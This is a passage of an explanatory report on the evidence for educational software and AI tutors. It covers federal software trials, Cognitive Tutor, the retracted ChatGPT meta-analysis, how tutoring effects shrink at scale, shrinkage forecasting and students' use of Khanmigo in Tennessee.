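Reviews limited to schools found much smaller effects. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper reviewed 26 reports on school mathematics and found that intelligent tutoring systems raised scores by about 0.05 SD, according to Kulik and Fletcher's summary. Effects were somewhat larger in studies that lasted less than a year. Slavin and colleagues averaged seven evaluations of Cognitive Tutor in middle and high schools that they judged acceptable, and found an effect of 0.12 SD. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse averaged six evaluations of Cognitive Tutor's high school algebra course and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

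*Upgrading Education with Technology* (Escueta, Nickow and colleagues, 2020) reviewed randomized trials and studies based on eligibility cutoffs for all kinds of educational technology. J-PAL's *Will Technology Transform Education for the Better?* (2020) summarizes the review's findings for developed countries. Twenty of 30 studies of practice software found a statistically significant gain, and in 15 of those 20 the software focused on mathematics. The few studies of reading software had mixed results. J-PAL sees "enormous promise" in practice software and suggests that some programs may help students as much as effective tutoring.

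This count makes the record look better than it is, because a study counts as positive if any version of the program worked. The 20 include a federal study in which one of ten products had a significant benefit, and a trial that found a gain only in its second year. Effect sizes are more useful for forecasting. Oreopoulos, who co-wrote the review, and Low put the effects in most field trials of mathematics practice software between 0.05 and 0.20 SD, which is the middle band of Kraft's benchmarks for education programs in general.

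### The US government's software study

In 2003 the US Department of Education commissioned the broadest test of whether software that schools could buy would raise students' test scores. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) covers the 2004–05 school year. Companies submitted 160 products, and the department chose 16, favoring those with some earlier evidence of success. The study included 132 schools in 33 districts, mostly with more poverty than average. Within each school, researchers randomly assigned volunteer teachers either to use a product or to teach as usual. Teachers in the second group could still use any other software they had, although the researchers had looked for schools without similar products.

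Students took standardized tests in the fall and the spring. The table gives the spring results for each group, with differences converted to standard deviations (SD) where the scale allows.

| Subject and grade | Students | Average score with the software | Average score without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, first grade | 2,619 | 50.2 | 49.5 | 0.03 SD |
| Reading, fourth grade | 2,265 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.02 SD |
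| Mathematics, sixth grade | 3,136 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 0.07 SD |
| Algebra | 1,404 | 37.3% correct | 38.1% correct | −0.8 percentage points |

In the first three rows, one national standard deviation is about 21 points. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but the sixth-grade result is within the range of 0.05 to 0.20 SD that later reviewers settled on. The study is better evidence against large effects than against small ones, although people often cite it as proof that educational software does not work.

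Nearly all the teachers had been trained, and about nine in ten said they would use the software again. Observers saw students in the software classes doing more work on their own, while their teachers lectured less and helped individuals more. A school that judged the products by teachers' opinions or by how busy the classroom looked would have thought them a success.

*Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) tested whether teachers became more effective with the software after a year's experience. It compared first-year and second-year results for the 115 teachers who stayed in the study. Results improved significantly in algebra, got significantly worse in sixth-grade mathematics, and did not change significantly in reading. Average use in these classes was modest, at about 14 hours in the first year and 11 in the second for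 sixth graders, and 22 and then 24 hours for algebra students.

The second report also gave separate results for ten products. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading program, had a significant positive effect. That may have been luck, because even if all ten products had no effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one significant gain.

J-PAL considers the study by Dynarski and colleagues hard to compare with others because it pooled many different products. That is a fair objection when asking whether a particular program works. But a district that has not yet chosen an AI tutor is also considering competing products that have some favorable evidence. The study also left support to the vendors and let teachers use the software as they liked or stop using it, as a school would after buying it.

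### Cognitive Tutor and ASSISTments

The federal study included Cognitive Tutor's algebra course, which had a slightly negative effect on 775 students. Kulik and Fletcher give the effect as −0.06 SD in one table and −0.10 in another. Pane and colleagues then compared the course with conventional algebra lessons on a much larger scale, in middle and high schools in seven states. J-PAL reports an effect of zero for students who took the course in the first year and 0.20 SD for those who took it in the second. Kulik and Fletcher list the 0.20 result with 9,840 students, who took a standardized test after one school year.

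Teachers may have needed a year to learn how to run the course, which combined software with a new way of teaching on days without it. The improvement among algebra teachers in the federal study supports this, but the decline in sixth grade shows that experience doesn't always help. A forecast based on 0.20 SD alone would leave out the first year. A school's average over its first two years with the course would be about 0.10 SD.

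The same approach lowered scores in geometry. In a trial with 699 students at eight high schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, those who used Cognitive Tutor's geometry course scored 0.19 SD lower on a standardized test than students in ordinary classes.

ASSISTments requires much less of a school. This homework program gives students feedback and guidance as they work through mathematics problems, then sends the results to their teacher. In a randomized trial in Maine, it raised average scores by 0.18 SD, although students used it for less than 30 to 40 minutes a week. Students at or below the median gained significantly more than those above it.

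California's home-computer trial found no gain. Neither students nor teachers in that trial got such feedback, but the two trials differed in too many other ways to show which feature mattered. J-PAL does mention a Chinese program that raised scores by combining free computers with educational software.

### Why some programs achieve more

The effect of practice software depends on what it replaces. Suppose an hour a week of software raises a student's score by 0.20 SD over a year. If the lesson it replaces would have raised the score by 0.15 SD, a trial will find an effect of 0.05 SD. If the lesson would have raised it by only 0.02 SD, because the teacher was often absent or the material was far too hard, the trial will find an effect of 0.18 SD for the same software.

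The main reason to expect more from software where ordinary teaching is weak comes from Oreopoulos and Low, who say that effects exceed the usual range when adaptive software replaces especially poor instruction. Their example is a 2019 study of Mindspark in Delhi by Muralidharan and colleagues. Mindspark sets exercises at each student's level. Brookings (2020) cites the same study as evidence that technology can tailor teaching to different students and give them more practice, but it calls the results of educational technology in general mostly disappointing.

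Matching the work to the student probably contributes to these larger effects. If some seventh graders cannot yet add fractions, they cannot follow a teacher who keeps to the seventh-grade curriculum, and large classes make it hard to teach several levels at once. Software can give each student different work. But in one trial that J-PAL lists, an adaptive program did no better than a version that gave everyone the same material. Adapting the work is likely to help most where students are far from the level of their lessons and their teachers cannot adjust.

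Extra teaching time can also make a program look more effective than its software is. A trial of after-school use measures the software and the added hours together, whereas students who use the software during mathematics lessons give up some teaching. Both kinds of trial give legitimate results, but a district that plans to use an AI tutor during existing lessons should not base its starting estimate on an after-school trial. A fair test of the software alone would give the comparison students the same extra time with a teacher or a workbook.

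Students who spend more time on practice software do not necessarily learn more. In the federal study, first graders whose teachers took part in both years averaged about 43 hours on the software in the first year, three times as much as the sixth graders, but the first-grade effect was close to zero. Classes that used the products more did not gain significantly more, except in fourth-grade reading. These comparisons cannot establish whether extra time helps, because teachers may have given more software time to classes that were already behind.

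What teachers do with the software also seems to matter. Oreopoulos and Low write that effects are larger where schools set aside time for it and teachers build it into their lessons. They also cite a 2024 study in which training and supporting teachers to organize practice raised both use and achievement. A report that half the class missed question six is useful only if the teacher goes over question six the next day. The gain from central monitoring in Ecuador suggests that checks from outside the classroom may also help.

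### A starting estimate for each setting

The estimates below are for the effect of assignment after about one school year. All except the last are for a broad standardized test. The ranges are judgments based on the trials and reviews above, not confidence intervals.

| Setting | Starting estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, software used in existing lessons with ordinary support | 0.05 SD | −0.05 to 0.12 SD |
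| School mathematics, regular scheduled use and teachers who act on the results | 0.12 SD | 0.05 to 0.20 SD |
| School reading, software used in existing lessons | 0.03 SD | −0.05 to 0.10 SD |
| Weak ordinary teaching, software matched to each student's level | 0.20 SD | 0.05 SD to well above 0.20 |
| University course, tested on the course's own exam | 0.30 SD | 0.10 to 0.60 SD |

The estimate for mathematics with ordinary support is close to the federal study's sixth-grade result and the average in Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review. A district should use this estimate unless it has definite plans to do more than buy licenses and train teachers. The estimate for well-supported mathematics is a compromise between Maine's 0.18 SD and the two-year average of about 0.10 SD for Cognitive Tutor's algebra course. To justify using that estimate, a school should be able to say when students will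 use the program, who will read the reports and what that person will do in response.

The reading estimate is the least certain of those for ordinary schools. It rests mainly on the federal study, which tested products that taught young children letters, sounds and words. J-PAL also describes a program that raised middle school students' reading comprehension by 0.20 to 0.53 SD by teaching them a technique for breaking down texts. A forecaster could start with a higher estimate for an AI tutor that teaches a specific method like this, but not for one that only discusses books.

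For schools with weak teaching, 0.20 SD is the top of the range for ordinary field trials. The true effect could be higher, as Oreopoulos and Low's account implies, but it could also be much lower if the schools lack working computers, reliable electricity or staff to supervise. Before using a higher estimate, a ministry should find out how much its students learn in a normal year and how far below the curriculum they are. If they learn almost nothing from their current lessons, they lose little by spending some of that time on software.

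The university estimate is much higher than the others mainly because the test is different. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper's review of college studies found an average gain of 0.37 SD over ordinary teaching. In the largest university study in Kulik and Fletcher's review, US Naval Academy students who used a physics program called Andes scored 0.25 SD higher on a local test. A college student who gains 0.30 SD on a course exam has not necessarily learned more than a seventh grader who gains 0.10 SD on a state test.

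All of these estimates apply only when the software sets problems and students work through them. The near-zero estimate for access alone still applies to a chatbot that responds only when students ask it questions.

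## Correcting the estimate for test choice, sponsor and scale

An effect size depends on how researchers run a study as well as on how much students learn. An honest trial by a company selling an AI tutor may show a gain of 0.70 SD, several times the starting estimates for school mathematics, yet a district that buys the tutor may see a much smaller gain. A forecaster using the trial has to allow for the test, the number of students and the sponsor, and then consider whether a pilot can grow into a program for thousands of students.

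The starting estimates for ordinary schools need little correction for test choice, sponsor or scale because they come mainly from standardized tests and large studies, such as the federal software study in 132 schools. The corrections are for newer and smaller studies that a forecaster wants to weigh against those estimates.

### Tests, sample sizes and sponsors

Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin measured several of these influences in *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (2016), which covers 645 evaluations of school programs. Average effects were about twice as large on tests the researchers had written as on independent tests. They were also about twice as large in small studies as in large ones, and in published articles as in unpublished reports.

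Programs look more effective on researchers' own tests because those tests cover what the program taught, as in the experiments behind Bloom's two-sigma claim. The gap between results on these tests and on others was even wider in evaluations of intelligent tutoring systems. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, found that the effects of human tutoring were also larger on researchers' own tests, by 0.22 SD after allowing for other differences between the studies.

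Small studies mislead mainly because of which results get published. Suppose a program truly raises scores by 0.10 SD, and many teams test it with 35 students in each group. The standard error, the typical distance by which chance moves a trial's result from the true effect, is then about 0.24 SD. A result must reach about 0.47 SD to be statistically significant. If journals publish only the significant gains, every published study will overstate the effect more than fourfold, although no team did anything wrong. Researchers call this publication bias. A program's true effect can also be larger in a small study, because a research team can help six teachers much more closely than six hundred.

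Developer sponsorship can also inflate results. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Betsy Wolf and colleagues, 2020) found that, even among studies screened for quality by the What Works Clearinghouse, effects were at least 50% larger when a program's developer had carried out or paid for the evaluation. It also found evidence that this was not simply because developers had tested better programs. A developer can raise a result without faking anything, for example by choosing enthusiastic schools, sending staff to help teachers, or leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

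Large trials with published plans and independent evaluators are much less open to bias from the choice of test or the sponsor. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative* (2019), by Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis, covers 141 such trials with more than a million students in total. Two funders, one in England and one in the United States, commissioned the trials. The average effect was 0.06 SD. Funders seldom pay for a large trial of a program they expect to fail, so 0.06 SD is roughly what a promising program achieves under a strict test.

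The corrections for these faults overlap, because the same study is often small, published and based on its authors' own test. A forecaster should therefore not halve a result once for each fault.

### The ChatGPT meta-analyses

These problems affect the best-known evidence on ChatGPT. In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan published a meta-analysis in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications* that combined the results of 51 studies. They concluded that ChatGPT raised learning performance by 0.87 SD, more than twice the average effect of human tutoring, and recommended using it widely in schools. The journal retracted the paper on April 22, 2026. By then readers had opened it 492,000 times, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026).

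The retraction notice mentions "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" without listing them, but critics had already made specific objections. Six days after the retracted paper appeared, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* (Bartoš, Martinková and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the same data. After adjusting for publication bias, it found much smaller effects and no evidence of a benefit.

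Ingebrigtsen and Lukic (2025), in *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, found many mistakes in the figures Wang and Fan took from the underlying studies. They asked for a retraction after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan did not resolve the problems. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), they read the paper's chart of results as implying an average closer to 0.5 than to 0.87 SD. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi noted that in 33 of the 51 studies, fewer than 35 students had used ChatGPT. Plagiarism Today also reports that Wang and Fan never replied when the publisher contacted them.

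The retraction discredits the average, but the underlying studies could still be sound. Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) therefore re-examined them in *Color Me Confounded*. Of the 51 studies, one was a duplicate, one was itself a meta-analysis, one had no proper comparison group, and one had already been retracted by another journal. These and two further exclusions left 46 comparisons between students with and without ChatGPT.

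Only four of the 46 comparisons clearly used the same teaching methods in both groups. In 17 the methods differed, and 16 of those differences favored ChatGPT, for instance because only the ChatGPT group got feedback or help with problems. The other 25 gave too little detail to judge. In eight comparisons, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test, so the test measured how well they performed with help rather than what they had learned.

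That left 28 comparisons with an unaided test of learning. ChatGPT users did significantly better in 18 of them, but only two of those 18 clearly kept teaching methods, practice and study time equal. Missing detail does not prove that a comparison was unfair, and when Lawson and colleagues gave studies the benefit of the doubt, 29 of the 46 passed. Still, a district can't base a purchase on studies that do not report what the comparison students were doing.

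Another influential meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues, reported an overall effect of 0.70 SD from 62 studies. It offers little independent support, because it included 31 of the 51 articles that Wang and Fan reviewed. *ChatGPT in education* (Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues, 2025) concluded that nobody could yet confidently attribute the gains in this literature to ChatGPT, and that the published averages might be too low or too high.

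Later syntheses disagree about the size of the effect:

| Synthesis | What it covers | Average effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* | 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses of AI in education, older systems included | 0.20 SD after allowing for publication bias, about a third of the unadjusted figure |
| Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues (2026), in *LLAMA LIMA* | 37 studies of generative AI in mathematics, up to October 2026 | 0.52 SD |
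| *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) | Generative AI in programming | between 0.06 and 0.21 SD, depending on which study is left out |

The mathematics result is the best remaining evidence for a large effect. Strohmaier and colleagues update their analysis every two months, exclude studies whose authors do not explain implausible data, and find no evidence of publication bias. But the studies they analyze average only about 160 participants, and just three of the 37 included a delayed test. They also note that few studies use standardized mathematics tests. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* reports that the choice of outcome measures seriously limits what researchers know about the effects of AI in education as a whole. Cheung and Slavin's comparison suggests halving the 0.52 SD effect to correct for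 the choice of test, which gives 0.26 SD, close to the 0.20 SD in the broader synthesis.

The effect also varied widely with how the technology was used. In the mathematics studies it was 0.68 SD where both groups had a teacher and one also had AI, 0.21 SD where neither group had a teacher, and 0.09 SD where AI replaced the teacher. Only four studies tested replacement, so the last figure is very uncertain. Still, a company that sells an AI tutor for independent study at home should not quote the 0.52 SD average, because most of the studies behind it took place alongside ordinary teaching.

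### How far one trial should move a forecast

A forecaster needs a rule for combining a new trial with a starting estimate. A simple average would give 70 students as much influence as decades of earlier research. The usual method is called shrinkage, because it pulls a surprising result back toward what is typical:

estimate = prior + w × (trial − prior)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

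The prior is the starting estimate. The prior variance is the square of the prior's standard deviation, which measures how widely the true effects of similar programs spread around that estimate. The weight w ranges from 0, which leaves the prior unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the trial's result.

Take a prior of 0.10 SD with a standard deviation of 0.10. This means that about two-thirds of similar programs have true effects between zero and 0.20 SD. A trial with about 35 students in each group then reports a gain of 0.70 SD, with a standard error of 0.25:

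w = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.25²) = 0.0100 / 0.0725 = 0.14

estimate = 0.10 + 0.14 × (0.70 − 0.10) = 0.18 SD

The trial nearly doubles the forecast but leaves it far below 0.70. A much larger trial, with a standard error of 0.05, would get a weight of 0.80, so a result of only 0.20 SD would also move the forecast to 0.18. Even large trials are often less precise than that. In Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's collection, the 95 percent confidence intervals averaged 0.30 SD in width, which implies a standard error of about 0.08 and a weight of about 0.6.

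The estimate depends heavily on the width of the prior. Anyone who thinks AI tutors differ in kind from earlier software, so that earlier results are a poor guide to them, can double the prior's standard deviation to 0.20. This raises the weight on the small trial to 0.39 and the estimate to 0.33 SD. Widening the prior is legitimate as long as they choose the width before they see the result.

Shrinkage corrects for chance but not for bias. If the researchers wrote the test, a forecaster should estimate what a broad test might have shown before applying shrinkage. Subtracting the 0.22 SD difference that Kraft and colleagues found for human tutoring leaves 0.48 SD, and the formula then gives 0.15 instead of 0.18.

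More small trials help only if they do not share the same faults. Four independent trials of this size that averaged 0.70 SD would have a combined standard error of about 0.125 and would raise the original forecast to 0.33. If all four teams wrote their own tests, however, averaging their results would not reduce that bias. A meta-analysis of 51 such studies would produce a very precise estimate with the same bias.

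### What happened when human tutoring grew

A program can also lose real effectiveness as it expands, and the best evidence of how much comes from human tutoring. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2020) combined 96 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.37 SD. Effects were larger when the tutors were teachers or trained staff than when they were volunteers or parents, and larger during the school day than after it. After the pandemic, results like these helped persuade American schools to spend billions of dollars on tutoring.

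To estimate what a large district should expect from tutoring, Kraft and colleagues then assembled 265 randomized trials. The average effect was 0.42 SD, but 59 percent of the trials tested programs for fewer than 100 students. The table shows the average effect for each program size and the share of American public school students whose districts would need a program that large if each district tutored 28 percent of its students.

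| Students assigned to tutoring | Average effect, all trials | Share of US public school students in districts of matching size |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD | 1% |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 SD | 8% |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 SD | 15% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD | 76% |

In American programs evaluated with standardized tests, the effect was 0.21 SD at 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD at 1,000 or more. Both are between a third and a half of the full-sample average. The figure for the largest programs is imprecise because only nine trials in the whole collection were that big. Effects tend to be even smaller in quasi-experiments on large programs. In eight districts that together tutored more than 12,000 students in 2022–23, the average effects were 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, and neither was statistically significant.

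A well-run human tutoring program raises scores by a third of a standard deviation (SD), but these results lower the target for AI tutors. An AI tutor that matched the average large program in the trials would raise scores by about half as much, and one that matched the tutoring in those eight districts would raise them by 0.07 SD or less.

One of four explanations Kraft and colleagues examined for the decline is that part of it comes from how studies are published and measured, not from the tutoring. They found no sign that p-values clustered just below the threshold for significance, but effects averaged 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed articles and 0.22 SD elsewhere, which could reflect publication bias. The way researchers calculate effect sizes may also make small programs look more effective. Most tutoring is for low-scoring students, whose scores vary less than those of all students. A 5-point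 gain is 0.25 SD if researchers divide by a standard deviation of 20 points for all students, but 0.50 SD if they divide by a standard deviation of 10 points for low-scoring students.

Tutoring also differs in large programs, which offer less one-to-one help and fewer hours. Programs for 1,000 or more students average 27 hours, compared with 39 in programs for 100 to 399. When Kraft and colleagues allowed for these and other differences in the programs and studies, the link between program size and effect weakened by about 30 percent.

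A third possibility is that growing programs take in students who benefit less. Small programs served higher proportions of English learners, students in special education and students from low-income families, and some earlier studies found larger gains among disadvantaged or low-scoring students.

The last explanation is that large programs are harder to run well. Few trials measured this, but later evaluations give examples. *Why Hasn’t Tutoring Been More Effective?* (Schwartz, 2025) describes a district where young children received about a third of the planned sessions. In the district's mathematics program, almost half of the students due for tutoring received none, because administrators had not told teachers that these students were in the study. Neither that program nor the district's reading program raised achievement overall.

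### Nashville and Chicago

Nashville handled staffing and attendance better than most large districts and still got small gains. Its program served nearly 7,000 students between 2021 and 2023. It began with college volunteers tutoring online, but staff lost time to software faults and missing headphones, and some children had to sit in hallways. The district then switched to its own teachers, who taught three or four students at a time. Average attendance rose from 16 sessions a semester to 24. Kraft's evaluation found a gain of 0.09 SD in reading and none in mathematics.

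The Hechinger Report gives two likely reasons. Tutors taught the same grade-level material as the students' ordinary lessons, although many students were months or years behind it. Meanwhile, students without tutoring were getting other help, such as small-group teaching or adaptive practice software, so the evaluation compared tutoring with a fairly good alternative. Most earlier studies had compared it with whole-class teaching alone.

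Tutoring has kept more of its effect where schools made it part of the timetable. *Not Too Late* (Guryan et al., 2023) reports two trials of Saga's daily tutoring in Chicago high schools, with 2,633 and 2,710 students. The tutoring raised mathematics scores by 0.16 and 0.37 SD among students who took part, so the average gain for everyone offered a place was lower. But the trials show that a program with more than 1,000 students can still produce a substantial gain.

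The wider record also suggests that a tutoring program's design can limit how much its effect shrinks as it grows. Kraft and colleagues looked separately at programs that tutored students in person during school hours, in groups of up to three, at least three times a week, for at least 15 hours in total and with a set curriculum. Among these programs, the average effect was 18 percent lower in those with 100 to 399 students than in those with fewer than 100. Across all programs, the drop was 42 percent. Large districts often give up some of these features to save money, and only one of the largest programs in the trials had them all.

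### Combining tutors with software

Some programs save money by having software do part of the tutor's work. *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (Monica Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Saga in which students attended a scheduled class, working with a tutor one day and with practice software the next. This version raised mathematics scores by about 0.2 SD and cost considerably less than daily tutoring.

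A hybrid program in Toronto relied on families instead. Teachers picked out struggling students in grades 4 to 8 who were already practising on Khan Academy at school. Randomly chosen families were then offered an online tutor to support that practice at home for about an hour a week. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) estimates that the offer raised mathematics test scores by 0.055 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.20. Students enjoyed mathematics more, and their report-card marks may have risen slightly. The main obstacle was getting families to take part, and the effects were larger in the second year, when more of them did.

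The two hybrids differed in students' ages, hours and tutors as well as in timetable, so the timetable may not explain the whole gap. It is also unclear whether working through a screen reduces the effect. Online human tutoring averages only 0.07 SD across six studies, but Kraft and colleagues found no significant disadvantage to tutoring online once they controlled for other features of the programs.

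### What AI changes about scale

An AI tutor removes the shortage of tutors. A district can offer one-to-one help to 10,000 students at once, and every student gets the same tutor no matter how many join. The district does not have to put four students in a group or end the program early because staff cost too much. It also avoids the problem Schwartz raises, that finding 100 strong tutors is harder than finding 10.

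How much this would recover is uncertain. Differences in design and in the studies accounted for only about 30 percent of the decline in human tutoring's effects, and AI would not remove all of those differences. For instance, effects were 0.19 SD lower when tutoring took place outside the school day rather than during it, and schools would also have to choose when students use an AI tutor. Large human programs may also lose some of their effect because their average tutor is weaker, but nobody has measured that loss.

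Attendance remains a problem and could get worse, because students can ignore software more easily than a human tutor. Nickow and colleagues also suggest that a personal relationship with a tutor may make students more positive about the subject. Software may not replace that relationship, but it could preserve it by assisting human tutors instead.

Fitting tutoring to lessons is partly a software problem. An AI tutor could find out that an eighth grader cannot add fractions and start there, which Nashville's tutors mostly did not do. But the school has to decide whether students may spend tutoring time on fifth-grade work while their class and the state exam cover eighth-grade material. Someone also has to tell teachers which students are in the program and make time for the tutoring, which the district in Schwartz's article failed to do for many students.

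A pilot of an AI tutor should therefore lose less of its effect as it expands than a pilot of human tutoring would, provided the larger program keeps the pilot's timetable and supervision. If 60 students used the tutor in a scheduled class with a researcher present, and the district plans to send 10,000 students a login, the pilot tested a different program. The near-zero estimate for access alone is a better starting point for the forecast than the pilot's result, even after shrinkage.

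## Estimating how much students will use the tutor

A forecaster has to estimate both how much students will use an AI tutor and how much each hour of use will help. For years, developers of practice software have recorded how many minutes students use it, and researchers now have similar records for AI tutors. Average use is often only a few minutes a week.

### The 5 percent problem

Studies of practice software often report gains only for students who used it as its maker recommended. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (Education Next, 2024) collects several such results. Students who followed the recommendations gained 0.26 SD in mathematics with Khan Academy, 0.22 SD with i-Ready, 0.20 SD with DreamBox and 0.14 SD with IXL. Khan Academy recommended at least 30 minutes a week, but only 4.7 percent of the students in its 99-district study practised that much. Holt writes that the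 shares for the other products are similarly low.

If 4.7 percent of students gain 0.26 SD and the rest gain nothing, a district's average gain is 0.26 × 0.047, or 0.012 SD. Lighter users probably gain something, but the average will still be far below 0.26. Buyers learn little about this gap from US federal rules. According to Holt, low-performing schools that spend certain federal funds must choose programs with evidence from at least 300 students, but the rules don't set what share of all users those students must make up. A company could meet the requirement with results from only the most enthusiastic 5 percent of 6,000 students.

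The 0.26 SD is probably too high even for the students who practised enough. According to the Fordham Institute's *Accelerating math achievement through customized practice*, the researchers could not assign students at random, so they compared four groups by weekly minutes of use, from none to more than 30, and adjusted for recorded differences. But motivation is hard to record. Suppose the students who practised more were keener and would have finished 0.15 SD ahead of their classmates without any software, and the software added 0.10 SD. Selection bias would then inflate the software's estimated effect to 0.25 SD.

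Motivation is only one reason why some students practise more. The DreamBox study found that the practices of teachers and schools explained more of the variation in use than students' preferences. That is encouraging for a district that wants to raise use, but the bias remains, because a teacher who gets a class to practise every week may also teach better in other ways. Sometimes the software discourages students. Holt describes a program that offered videos explaining difficult concepts but deducted points from students who watched them, so few did.

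### What an hour of practice adds

Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, estimated the benefit of practice in a way that avoids much of this bias. They used three years of records on more than 200,000 students in districts that had licensed Khan Academy's mathematics program. Yamkovenko, a co-author, explains the method in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. For a student in a class of 30, the researchers used the average minutes of the other 29 instead of the student's own, so a student who practises for hours at home does not count as a heavy user unless the rest of the class practises too. They also compared each student and each teacher with themselves in other years, which removes lasting differences in motivation or teaching skill.

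A teacher who increased mathematics practice in one year may also have improved something else that year. If so, reading scores might have risen along with mathematics practice, but they did not. Comparing whole schools instead of classes gave nearly the same results. The study is still a quasi-experiment, and its authors are not fully independent. Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) discloses that two of the five work for Khan Academy and that Emma Brunskill of Stanford serves on Khan Academy's research advisory board.

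Classes that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD compared with no practice, or 0.0047 SD per hour. The gains rose in roughly a straight line from the first hours, although Brunskill had expected students to need some minimum amount of practice before they benefited. The projected gain at 30 minutes a week was 0.085 SD, a third of what Khan Academy's earlier study had reported for students who practised that much. The two studies used different comparisons, but selection bias probably explains much of the gap.

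How students spend the time also matters. Oreopoulos and Low report a gain of 0.0086 SD per hour in classes that efficiently turned practice into mastered skills. Brunskill advises teachers to track students' progress through the skills instead of their minutes. Her data cover only zero to about 30 hours a year, so they are not a basis for predicting the effect of 100 hours. Few students come near 30 hours. The average is about six hours a year, and Brunskill says people who hear that figure ask whether it is weekly.

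### Practice and conversation in Tennessee

Eames and colleagues measured practice without an AI tutor. From 2024 to 2026, Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In 18 middle schools, students who had fallen behind in mathematics already attended a compulsory extra session of 25 to 40 minutes every day, in groups of about four to eight. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo available. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching, worksheets and other software. Across the 18 schools, 53 grades took part, 28 of them assigned to Khan Academy.

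Assignment to Khan Academy raised mathematics scores by 0.02 SD in the first year, which was indistinguishable from zero, and by 0.084 SD in the second. Chance could explain the difference between the years, and the combined estimate of 0.062 SD per year falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Khan Academy also used the test, called MAP, to choose each student's exercises, which might have favored the program. The August 2026 paper did not yet include results from Tennessee's annual exam, which would be a useful check.

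The 0.14 SD that Khan prefers is an estimate of the effect of a full year of participation, based on the second-year result of 0.084 SD. Because some students left the sessions early, those assigned to Khan Academy spent only about 60 percent of their terms in the sessions, so Oreopoulos and Low divided 0.084 by 0.6. The estimate isn't based only on the students who stayed, but it will be too high if students who left kept benefiting from what they had learned.

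In the sessions, students practised a good deal but wrote little to Khanmigo. Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages that 563 students sent in the second year to records of about 100,000 exercise sessions, each running from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Although 96 percent of the students sent Khanmigo at least one message, the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. When students wrote after a mistake, they typically sent three messages. The table shows what all the messages contained.

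| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as a request to check an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk," giving up, or asking for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers may reflect minimal effort, but they may also reflect the tutor's questions, since "What is the next side length?" calls for a number. A clearer sign of low engagement is that only about one message in seven contained a student's own question or reasoning.

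Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains came mainly from structured practice. The gain per hour was close to what Eames and colleagues found without an AI tutor. Among students assigned to the program, those who mastered more skills improved more, while the number of chats made no difference once the researchers accounted for skills mastered. Students chose how much to chat, so this comparison can't show that conversation was useless. The trial also can't rule out that the tutor helped when students used it.

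Such a benefit would have been too small to detect. Suppose a year's practice alone raises scores by 0.07 SD, and messaging Khanmigo during an exercise session doubles the gain from that session. The median student messaged it in 14 percent of all sessions, so the tutor would add only 0.01 SD. If students messaged it in half of all sessions, it would add 0.035 SD. A forecast for an AI tutor attached to practice software therefore needs to estimate both how long students will practise and how often they will use the tutor during practice.

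### Khan Academy's redesign

Khan had reached a similar view of students' behavior before the trial results came out. He told Barnum (2026), in *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan*, that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students. He compared it to a tutor sitting at the back of a classroom, waiting for students to come over: "Some will; most won't." Students also have to know what they don't understand to ask for help, and struggling students often can't put that into a question.

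Khan Academy has since rebuilt the program because, as a spokesperson told Chalkbeat (2026), "students were not seeking out Khanmigo's help as much as we had hoped." Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, describes the new version. Khanmigo now opens by itself after a wrong answer and offers to work through the problem. Students who ask for help before trying get little more than a hint. Khan Academy also plans to count problems that students redo with Khanmigo toward finishing the exercise. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* adds that the tutor receives information about which earlier skills the student has mastered, so it can suggest a review.

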